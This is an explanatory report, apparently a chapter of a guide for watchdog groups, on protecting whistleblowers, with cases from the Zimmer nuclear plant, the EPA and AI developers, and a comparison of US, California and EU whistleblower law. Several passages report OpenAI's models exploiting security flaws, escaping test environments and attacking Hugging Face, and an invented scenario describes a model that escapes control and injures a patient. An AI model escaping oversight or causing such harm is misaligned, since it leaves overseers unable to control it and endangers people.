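An employee should make first contact away from work, either through an encrypted service such as Signal on a device the employer does not own, or in person with both phones left at home. Employers can usually see what staff do on company networks, so a message from a work account may give the source away before the group replies. The group should explain from the start that it can promise to resist a demand for the source's name, but cannot guarantee that nobody will work it out. The Government Accountability Project says more than 95 percent of whistleblowers first raise the problem inside their organisation, and managers who remember the complaint will have a good idea who is behind the story.

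Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantánamo Bay, leaked the names of detainees to a New York nonprofit without contacting it first. In 2005 he printed a list of the names and posted it anonymously, inside a Valentine's card, to one of the nonprofit's lawyers. She did not know what to do with it, so she asked a judge's clerk. The court told her to give it to the Justice Department, and the FBI easily traced it to Diaz. He was sentenced to six months in prison and lost his licence to practise law. A year after he posted the card, the Associated Press obtained the names through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

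Before handing over any documents, the employee should talk to a lawyer who knows whistleblower law and represents only the employee, because an advocacy group has no formal duty of loyalty to its source. Some American laws protect only people who report to particular bodies in a particular order, so an employee who goes to a watchdog group first can lose protection without knowing it. Talking to a lawyer can also keep the employee's account confidential, but attorney-client privilege applies only if the person is seeking legal advice, and it can be lost if a campaigner sits in on the meeting. Without privilege, a company or an agency can try to subpoena the group. In 1987 a federal court refused to make the Government Accountability Project (GAP) identify nuclear workers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, but GAP had to rely on a constitutional right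 of association because no law explicitly protects an advocacy group's sources. The owner of the Midland nuclear plant in Michigan also wanted to subpoena GAP for workers' affidavits. NRC staff objected that an investigation by the company might intimidate witnesses.

The group then has to find out how the employee knows. Someone who watched an inspector sign a form without opening the valve can give evidence about it, while someone who only heard about it can suggest whom to ask. Motive matters less than people tend to expect, since an angry employee can hold a genuine document. But anger, a pending compensation claim or the hope of a reward may affect which pages the employee leaves out, so the group should ask about all three. Some people also approach groups to discredit a real source, as GAP found in the case of the drug-safety researcher David Graham. After the interview, the source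 should read and confirm the group's write-up so that the group doesn't publish a statement the source later disowns.

Insiders are safest when they take only the documents that prove the point. When Gale Norton was US interior secretary under George W. Bush, a senator asked her how oil drilling in an Arctic refuge would affect a caribou herd. Employees of the Fish and Wildlife Service gave PEER two letters, one with the agency's answers and the other with the answers Norton actually sent the senator. Anyone who compared them could see that she had played down the effects. The *Washington Post* ran the story, Norton admitted a mistake, which she blamed on copying, and nobody ever revealed the sources. A bulk download would have been easier to detect, and it might have contained private information that gave the employer a fair reason to complain. GAP also suggests that groups ask the source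 how they could obtain supporting documents, rather than ask the source to supply them. Directly requesting classified papers may itself be illegal.

A document can identify its source even after the name is removed. Office files can record who edited them, photographs can record where they were taken, and most printers add tiny dots that identify the machine. Such marks appear to have exposed Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who leaked a classified report in 2017. Some organisations also vary the wording or formatting between copies so that they can trace leaks. Retyping a document removes the dots but keeps any altered wording, and it makes it harder for a reader to judge whether the document is real. The group therefore needs to keep an untouched original somewhere safe, preferably with the source's lawyer, and should not try to verify it by showing it to a second employee.

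A group can expose a source without publishing anything. *The Intercept*, a news site, used FOIA to ask the FBI for documents that an agent, Terry Albury, had already leaked to the site. The FBI apparently matched the requests against its records of what Albury had opened, and he pleaded guilty to leaking classified information. A broader request would have been safer. POGO, by contrast, knew one of its sources only as "Ed", an employee who mailed it papers about waste on the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. He telephoned every other day to answer questions. When federal agents came to POGO's office and demanded his name, the staff didn't know it.

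The source and the group should also agree in advance who decides what to publish and when. Devine and colleagues warn that without an agreement, the group has "a blank check". The group may want the source to go public before a vote, while the source wants to keep working and learn more. But staying hidden makes it harder to win a retaliation lawsuit, because the employee has to show that the employer knew about the disclosure. A sensible agreement gives the source a veto over anything that could identify them and leaves the group free to draw its own conclusions.

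### The detective at Zimmer

In December 1979 Cincinnati Gas & Electric hired a private detective, Thomas Applegate, to catch workers padding their timecards at the Zimmer nuclear plant, then under construction in Moscow, Ohio. Applegate posed as a cost accounting engineer for about four weeks, which let him go anywhere on the site. He found the cheating, but he also came to believe that a fifth of the prefabricated piping had faulty welds and that managers were pressuring the radiographers, contractors who x-rayed welds for hidden flaws. The utility was pleased with his timecard findings and ignored the rest. When he persisted, it ended his job, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Request for an Investigation Pursuant to 5 USC §1206(b)(7)*.

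Applegate's reports may have hurt the people who had helped him. He had told the utility which workers criticised its safety practices. After he left, it dismissed employees who had criticised those practices and were also targets of the timecard investigation. The utility told them about his part in the investigation, and some of them threatened his life. A federal official who spoke to Applegate noted that he had locked himself in his home and did not trust the NRC. Applegate hoped the pressure would ease once somebody in the government had his reports.

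The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed to investigate only after Applegate contacted its chairman's office. Its regional investigators took up two complaints about welds and one about a shortcut in flushing the pipes. They left out the pressure on the radiographers, along with much of the material about theft, drinking and belt buckles that workers had made from nuclear-grade steel. Those lurid details may have made it easier to treat Applegate as a crank. The investigators' July 1980 report rejected his claims about the welds. The NRC sent the utility a notice of violation with the report, but construction continued.

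Applegate then went to GAP, where a lawyer, Thomas Devine, took the case. Devine repeated the charges against the plant and also accused the NRC's investigator of mismanagement. In December 1980 he filed the complaint with the Office of the Special Counsel, a federal body that could require the head of another agency to answer a disclosure in writing. The NRC's chairman therefore had to answer charges that the regional office could ignore when they came only from Applegate, a dismissed detective. The NRC's internal auditors then examined the first investigation, and the regional office investigated the plant again, this time with its director, James Keppler, personally involved.

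GAP agreed with the auditors on how they would keep its material confidential, and the auditors included the handling rules when they passed its documents to other NRC staff. By 26 February 1981, when Applegate and Devine answered questions under oath, GAP had also given the NRC affidavits from more witnesses and a list of other people to interview. Applegate advised the investigators to write to these people or visit them at home, because an unexpected call from the NRC would frighten them.

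The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Transcript of Taped Meeting Between Members of the Region III Staff* (1981) also shows the limits of what Applegate knew firsthand. He believed somebody had broken into the radiographers' trailer and taken inspection records, and other people had given him the names of suspects. When an inspector asked which documents were missing, Applegate did not know whether any were. Devine suggested that the NRC ask the radiography company for its files, which would show whether the people complaining were mistaken. He added that witnesses who had first denied any break-in were becoming more willing to discuss it.

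The auditors reported in August 1981 that the first investigation had been unsatisfactory and had wrongly rejected the claims about welds. While the NRC's man was reviewing the paperwork on certain welds, construction crews were repairing the same welds without recording it. In November the regional office published interim findings of 40 violations, with nearly 1,000 examples. The Miami Valley Power Project (1982), a local group that GAP represented, set out how the NRC arrived at its fine of $200,000, the largest so far for a nuclear plant under construction:

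- $50,000 for false quality records,
- $50,000 for harassing and retaliating against quality inspectors, and
- $100,000 for failing to document and run an adequate quality programme.

The utility paid in February 1982, and the NRC let it keep building while it checked the earlier work. GAP interviewed workers for another three months and then petitioned the commission to stop construction. Two of the workers, Richard Reiter and a pipefitting foreman named James Tyner, swore that crews had built from informal sketches before the designers approved the changes. GAP attached company papers that supported them. At a meeting in 1975, the utility and its main contractor had recorded that inspectors must not use such sketches for final inspection. A contractor's memo from 1980 listed 49 packages of supports that inspectors were checking against sketches anyway.

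The checks on earlier work were also revealing defects. A second petition that the Miami Valley Power Project filed the same day quotes Keppler's figures: 253 of 259 cable-tray connections and about 150 of 208 steel beams in the control room departed from requirements in some way. Many of these faults may have been minor, but nobody could say which ones.

The owners described the plant as 97 percent complete. That figure measured how much they had installed, and Keppler's office conceded that it could not determine the quality of the work. In November 1982 the NRC stopped construction. Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant* reports that the owners had by then, or soon after, spent $1.6 billion on a plant they had once expected to cost $240 million, and that Bechtel, an engineering firm they had called in, estimated the final cost at $3.1 billion. In January 1984 the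 owners decided to convert the plant to coal, and it opened in 1991.

### Why many witnesses achieved what one could not

When only one person complained, the NRC could narrow the case to a few pipes, check the paperwork and close it. That was much harder when a pipefitter, a records engineer and several inspectors described the same habits in different parts of the plant over several years. Keppler later told the commission that his staff had treated bad records, faulty work and harassment as separate problems, when all three came from the failure of the quality programme.

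The later witnesses also knew more. Applegate had spent four weeks on the site and had no background in nuclear construction, while Tyner had worked at the site for five years. Each person who spoke out made it a little safer for the next. By late 1982, current and former employees were still bringing evidence to GAP, according to the Miami Valley Power Project.

GAP does not deserve all the credit. In January 1981 a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigator was already looking into four allegations from a former quality inspector at Zimmer, and only the NRC could make the utility open its records and re-examine the steel. Not every witness added something useful. One worker, whom the NRC called "Individual A," worried that concrete would clog some floor drains, but this turned out to have no bearing on safety. Rising costs probably did as much as the defects to end the project, although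 the two were connected, since the owners could not license the plant without finding and repairing bad work. Without Devine's complaint about the first investigation, however, the witnesses might have given their evidence to the same people who had rejected Applegate's.

### The EPA's chemical assessors

In the summer of 2021, PEER took a complaint to the EPA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, on behalf of four scientists who assessed new chemicals before companies could sell them. The scientists said that managers had deleted warnings about cancer, nerve damage and harm to unborn children from their assessments, or rewritten the conclusions so that a chemical no longer seemed to pose a risk. They supplied internal e-mails and details of changes to particular assessments. As with Norton's letters, an investigator could compare what a scientist had written with what the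 agency adopted, without assessing the chemical's toxicity from scratch.

The scientists let reporters use their names. They were also complaining of retaliation, so secrecy would have weakened their case. In 2023 the inspector general reported that the new-chemicals programme lacked complete guidance for its reviews, and in September 2024 he found that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists for scientific dissent. These findings support the scientists' account of how the office treated them, but do not show that any particular chemical was unsafe. The findings also took more than three years, during which the office kept approving chemicals.

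### Where an AI employee can go

Before employees of an AI developer have a complaint, they often have a question, such as whether a test result is as bad as it looks or whether somebody has already dealt with it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service for them called Third Opinion. An employee sends a question anonymously, without revealing anything confidential, and the initiative looks for independent experts who can answer it and passes back their answers. This helps employees check their understanding before anybody has disclosed anything, although an expert who cannot see the details may be able to answer only in general terms.

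Psst tries to reduce the isolation of employees who notice a problem. An employee leaves an encrypted account of the problem in what Psst calls a digital safe, and Psst looks for other accounts of the same problem. If it finds a match, its lawyers can help the employees act together, so that no one has to go first. GAP did something similar by hand at Zimmer. The method works only if a second person submits an account, which may never happen at a small company.

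Other organizations offer more general help. The Signals Network gives whistleblowers legal, psychological and media support. The Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide, lists several more organizations, including WHISPeR, which provides affordable legal representation to journalists' sources. Little public information exists on how many AI employees have used these services, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

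### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The *New York Times* saw the messages and reported on them in September, in a story The Straits Times also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* by Marcus (2026) includes a longer extract.

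Like the Texas A&M e-mails, these messages are valuable because their dates show what executives had heard before anything went wrong. OpenAI's own technical report gives them some support. As Sabin (2026) described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. But the messages were about monitoring in general and do not prove that the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

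The newspaper withheld the two names from its readers, but OpenAI almost certainly knew them because its executives had received the e-mails. The public also learned of the warnings only after the attack. A watchdog group that had seen them earlier could at least have asked whether OpenAI was following its published safety framework.

Someone who resigns publicly, as David Robinson did in October 2026, can disclose a problem without copying documents, so the employer has less to sue over and no copying to trace in its access logs. The public hears from a named person who was in a position to know and gave up a job to speak, but it has no way to check the account. The employer can answer that a former colleague misunderstood or disagreed with a reasonable decision. Once a lawyer has checked what the person may say, a watchdog group can make the account easier to verify by asking for dates,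 the names of relevant records and the roles of others who were present.

### A small and traceable group of sources

Zimmer employed large numbers of people in many trades, and many worked for contractors and later moved on. In early 1981, NRC staff were interviewing former Zimmer workers at a nuclear plant in Virginia. At a frontier AI developer, far fewer people know about any one safety test, perhaps a dozen in some cases. They work on company systems that can record who opened which file and when. Devine and colleagues warn that an employee may be suspected just for being one of the few who printed or emailed a document that later leaks.

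AI staff also have more money to lose. Many are very well paid and own shares in their employer, so a damaging story can cost them directly even if nobody learns who was behind it. But savings and a strong job market make it easier for them to leave than it might have been for a pipefitter with a family. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), they may still hesitate to talk to outsiders after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information, an accusation the researchers dispute.

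Complaining in large numbers did not protect nuclear workers from retaliation. The Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'* counted 687 complaints of retaliation from workers at American nuclear plants between 2010 and 2016. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated about a third of them and upheld none.

A group that monitors AI developers should look beyond current safety staff. Former employees, contractors who test models, outside evaluators and corporate customers all see part of what happens, and fewer of them depend on the developer for a salary. The group can also survey employees, as PEER and its partners have done at government agencies, so that the results reflect many people's views without identifying anyone. At a small company, it would have to withhold answers from very small teams to protect anonymity. An employee who can't safely hand over a document can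 still explain what a published one means, or point out which sentence in a system card deserves a closer look.

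## What the law protects when an insider speaks

American law protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing to particular recipients, which rarely include watchdog groups or newspapers. An employer usually may not punish an employee for sending a damning test report to the California attorney general, but can probably dismiss them for sending it to a watchdog group. European law can also protect people who go public, but only on certain conditions.

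The table shows the position of an employee of a private AI developer.

| Who receives the disclosure | US federal law | California law, including SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or law enforcement | Protection from retaliation only on subjects that a specific statute covers, such as securities fraud. Immunity from trade-secret claims for confidential reports of suspected violations | Any employee may report a suspected violation of law. Certain safety staff may also report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, without having to report internally first |
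| Own lawyer | Usually privileged, with the same trade-secret immunity | Usually privileged. The federal immunity also blocks state trade-secret claims, but the whistleblower sections do not list lawyers as recipients | National rules on legal privilege apply. Telling a lawyer does not count as a report |
| Employer's internal channel | Only under specific statutes | Yes for suspected violations, if the recipient is a superior or can investigate or correct the problem. Certain safety staff may also report a catastrophic danger | Yes |
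| Watchdog group | No general protection | No | Only if it amounts to public disclosure and meets the conditions for that |
| Press | No general protection | No | Only if it meets those conditions, or if national press-freedom rules protect the source |

American labour law lets most employees discuss their pay and working conditions with outsiders, including reporters, but a warning about a dangerous model usually concerns neither.

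### Federal law and the trade-secret immunity

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to a superior. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives stronger remedies, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that only people who reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can claim them. These laws protect an employee who reports a skipped safety test only if the lapse also involves fraud, for example because the company misled investors about it.

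*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses OpenAI's escaped models as an example. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing them, because the danger did not obviously involve breaking a law.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses a different threat, a lawsuit by the company. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. It extends to contractors and consultants, whom many whistleblower laws leave out.

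This immunity does not stop an employer from dismissing someone, apply to a danger that breaks no law, or excuse breaking into files the person had no right to open. The statute allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so someone who passes a document to the government through a watchdog group may be able to argue that the immunity applies, but that argument fails if the group publishes the document. Employers must mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement or refer there to a policy that explains it. If they don't, they cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

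### When European law protects going public

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. It applies to employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. Each member state has to put it into national law. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU AI Act. Before then, someone reporting an AI developer had to show that the breach fell into another listed field, such as product safety or data protection.

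A person can report to the company or to a public authority, in either order. Going public needs more. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and one of these conditions must hold:

- The person reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- The person has reasonable grounds to think the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
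- The person has reasonable grounds to think that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because somebody could destroy the evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

The Directive's preamble mentions civil society organisations and the media as routes for making information public. Handing a document privately to a watchdog group for advice may not count as public disclosure, and a careful group would assume that it doesn't.

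Someone who meets the conditions is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, as long as they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the employer dismisses them, it has to prove it had other reasons. These protections matter to staff in the developers' offices in Dublin or Paris, but they are of little use to an engineer in San Francisco, whose employment falls under California law. Google DeepMind's employees in London have to rely on Britain's own whistleblower law.

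### How a nuclear worker's complaint proceeds

American nuclear workers have had their own whistleblower law since 1978, now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. It covers employees of companies that hold or are seeking a licence from the NRC, and of those companies' contractors and subcontractors. It protects them when they tell their employer about a suspected violation of nuclear law, refuse to take part in one after pointing it out, testify before Congress, or start or assist an official proceeding. Courts had disagreed about whether the law covered complaints made only inside the company, so Congress explicitly included them in 1992.

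The statute also covers help with "any other action" to carry out the purposes of nuclear safety law. A worker who helps a watchdog group prepare a petition to the NRC, as James Tyner did at Zimmer, could argue that this phrase covers that help. California's AI law has no similar phrase.

A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration investigates. The worker must show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The employer can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and appeal the result, first within the department and then to a federal court. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, the worker can start again in a federal trial court. A worker who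 wins can get the job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal costs.

The NRC handles the safety problem separately from the worker's retaliation case. It must not delay addressing a substantial hazard because that case is pending, or treat a loss in that case as evidence that the hazard did not exist. The Better Government Association counted 687 retaliation complaints, none of which the NRC upheld. Those complaints belong to a third process, in which the NRC can penalise the operator but cannot give the worker the job back.

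### Whom California protects

California has two layers of protection. The older one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees in every industry. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation happened.

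SB 53 made this older section much more useful for AI, because a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* therefore concludes that any employee can report a large developer to the government for ignoring its framework, making a misleading safety statement, or not reporting an incident that it should have.

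The newer layer, section 1107.1, covers reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, but it protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is not yet clear who fits that definition. The Labor Code counts a model theft that causes loss of property as a critical safety incident, so an information security engineer might qualify. But a court could also limit "covered employee" to members of the safety team.

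A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports, is not on that list, so an employee who warns it of a danger is protected only if the warning also concerns a violation of law. The institute adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the act does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

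Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to the board. But nothing explicitly forbids a developer from trying to identify anyone who reports anonymously.

The act does not cover the staff of outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to attack a model in search of weaknesses. Some employees cannot tell whether their company is covered. In January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers.

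#### The dispute over the narrow definition

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these people. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns on surveillance, supported an early draft but criticised the final version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk could cause enough damage for the act to apply.

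The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, car making and railways, which protect contractors and let people report any safety hazard. A covered AI employee can report a catastrophic danger in advance, so the comparison goes too far in listing AI employees as unprotected before harm occurs. Rosenberg's objection is harder to answer. If an engineer expects an accident to injure 20 people, the danger is well below the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the engineer has no protection for reporting it unless it also involves a violation of law. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold.

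Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. He said Encode wanted to protect the public while taking developers' concern for their trade secrets seriously. Wiener, the act's author, called it "a very bold new step" because it protects reports of practices that may not break any law.

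Gandhi's point about trade secrets is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than to limit who may make one. A contractor who tells the attorney general in confidence gives nothing to a competitor, and federal law already protects that contractor from a trade-secret claim if the report concerns a suspected violation. The concern about unfounded complaints is stronger, because each one takes up the company's and the state's time. But the act already requires reasonable cause, and contractors would have to meet that standard too.

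#### What a dismissed employee can win

An employee who sues under California's new section has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and successful plaintiffs can recover their legal fees.

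The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks SB 53's publication rules. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the damages and publicity from a lawsuit are likely to matter far more than a $10,000 fine.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone broke a law. Federal employees already have protection under that standard. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower clauses.

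Congress had enacted none of these by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues judged the defence bill the best chance of a vote. The Grassley bill would help an employee who goes to a federal agency or Congress about a danger that falls below California's threshold. It would not generally protect someone who goes to a watchdog group, because the outside recipients it lists are government bodies.

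### OpenAI's former leaving agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and some who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. William Saunders, another former employee, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it.

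Vox published the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI then removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork, said it would not cancel anyone's earned shares, and released former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stopping employees from going to regulators. That October, OpenAI published a policy on how staff can raise concerns.

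SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. None of these changes ended the ordinary duty of confidentiality. A former OpenAI employee can call the company reckless but can still be sued for revealing how a model works.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough to use.

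OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, it spoke of a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it did not describe the violations publicly (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

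OpenAI suspected the three researchers of sharing model designs with an outside expert over the messaging service Signal, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution for a source, but they also left the researchers with no record to show that the chats were harmless.

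The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each of them had a different account of what happened:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
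- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. The letter says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. The letter says she opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

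They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about OpenAI's less monitorable model designs. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI has not released evidence that would let outsiders choose between these accounts. The letter is specific enough that somebody inside the company could confirm whether Wang reported the e-mail when she says she did, and whether Balesni's managers knew what he was sharing. OpenAI's description of misconduct is too general for outsiders to test in this way.

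#### Whether the law should protect such disclosures

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were justified. He pointed out that California protects employees who go to the government or to the right people within the company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and said the law "probably shouldn't" protect them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

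The table supports him on the law. All three may well have been covered employees under SB 53, but the law does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients. They would have a stronger case if they had also reported a violation or a catastrophic danger to managers, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. Balesni's discussions with executives might count, depending on what he told them. If Korbak is right that talking to METR was his job, he was following instructions rather than blowing the whistle, and the whistleblower laws barely address cases where a company changes its mind about what it told an employee to do.

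Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch see the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot be left to police themselves. They point out that OpenAI joined other developers in a White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators, then days later dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. They argue that under such voluntary arrangements, a company shares what it likes and hides the rest. They also cite incidents that OpenAI disclosed only after outsiders had found them.

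Scorah and Koch help run organisations that support AI whistleblowers, so they have an interest in wider protection, but their argument is still a serious answer to Bullock. Sending employees to the government makes sense if the government can act on their reports. However, the attorney general has no clear power to intervene when something is dangerous but legal, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot order a company to change anything. But a law that protected every disclosure to a private group would also protect an employee who gave a model's design to any group that called itself a safety organisation. The EU's conditions are a middle course. An employee normally goes to an authority first and can go public if the authority fails to act.

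#### What has happened since

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, sent Altman a letter asking him to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, but the letter does not have the force of a subpoena.

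California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, if they reasonably believe the information shows a violation of law. It therefore covers current OpenAI staff who give such information to the attorney general for this inquiry.

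### The xAI engineer's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, raised safety concerns inside the company. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and his supervisor, rejected his safety measures and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), neither company immediately responded to the allegations.

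Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so his case depends on older California law, which requires him to link his warnings to a violation. That may explain why his complaint says he warned that the lack of safety work "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A court may find that he was warning about possible future violations, which is weaker than reporting one that had already happened. But Kim did speak to a protected recipient, so the dispute can center on what he told his superiors and why Ba dismissed him.

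### An invented case: the unreported incident log

In this invented example, an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco has an incident log showing that the company lost control of a model on 2 March, the model disabled equipment at a clinic, and a patient was injured. Staff discovered this on 3 March, which gave the company until 18 March to report it to the state. On 10 April, a manager tells the engineer that the company has decided not to report it.

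She can take the log to her own lawyer. Federal law protects her from a trade-secret claim if she does so in confidence and only to report the suspected violation. The lawyer can then help her report to the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general. She doesn't have to be on the safety team, because her company would violate SB 53 by failing to report the incident. She also doesn't have to be right, as long as she has reasonable cause, which the manager's remark helps to show.

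The lawyer will probably tell her to leave out technical details that the state doesn't need. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the federal immunity protects her from a trade-secret lawsuit but not from dismissal. A short statement with the date of the incident, the injury and the manager's remark would raise fewer problems than the full log.

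She could also complain to a manager who has authority to correct the failure. California law protects that too, but if only six people have opened the log, the company will soon guess who complained even if she uses an anonymous channel.

If she gives the log to a watchdog group or a reporter, she loses these protections for that disclosure. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, even if the log is accurate and the public ought to know about it. An earlier report to the attorney general would still be protected, but she would have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would argue that it dismissed her for the leak.

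If she worked for the company in Dublin and the log showed a breach of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, she could tell the company or the responsible authority. If nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases, she could go public, including through a watchdog group. She could go public immediately if she had good reason to think the model was about to injure somebody else.

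## Finding lapses from public evidence

Some safety lapses leave traces outside the company, so a watchdog group can find them without asking an employee to risk losing their job by handing over an incident log. The group can measure an effect, such as pollution from an exhaust pipe or messages on a public website. It can also compare what a company promised with what it has published about its own conduct.

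### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that researches vehicle pollution, knew by 2012 that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. These gases damage the lungs and help form smog. American limits were much stricter, so the council expected the American versions to be cleaner, and it wanted to show European regulators that cleaner diesels were possible. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, for about $50,000 according to press reports, to test three diesel cars in California: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

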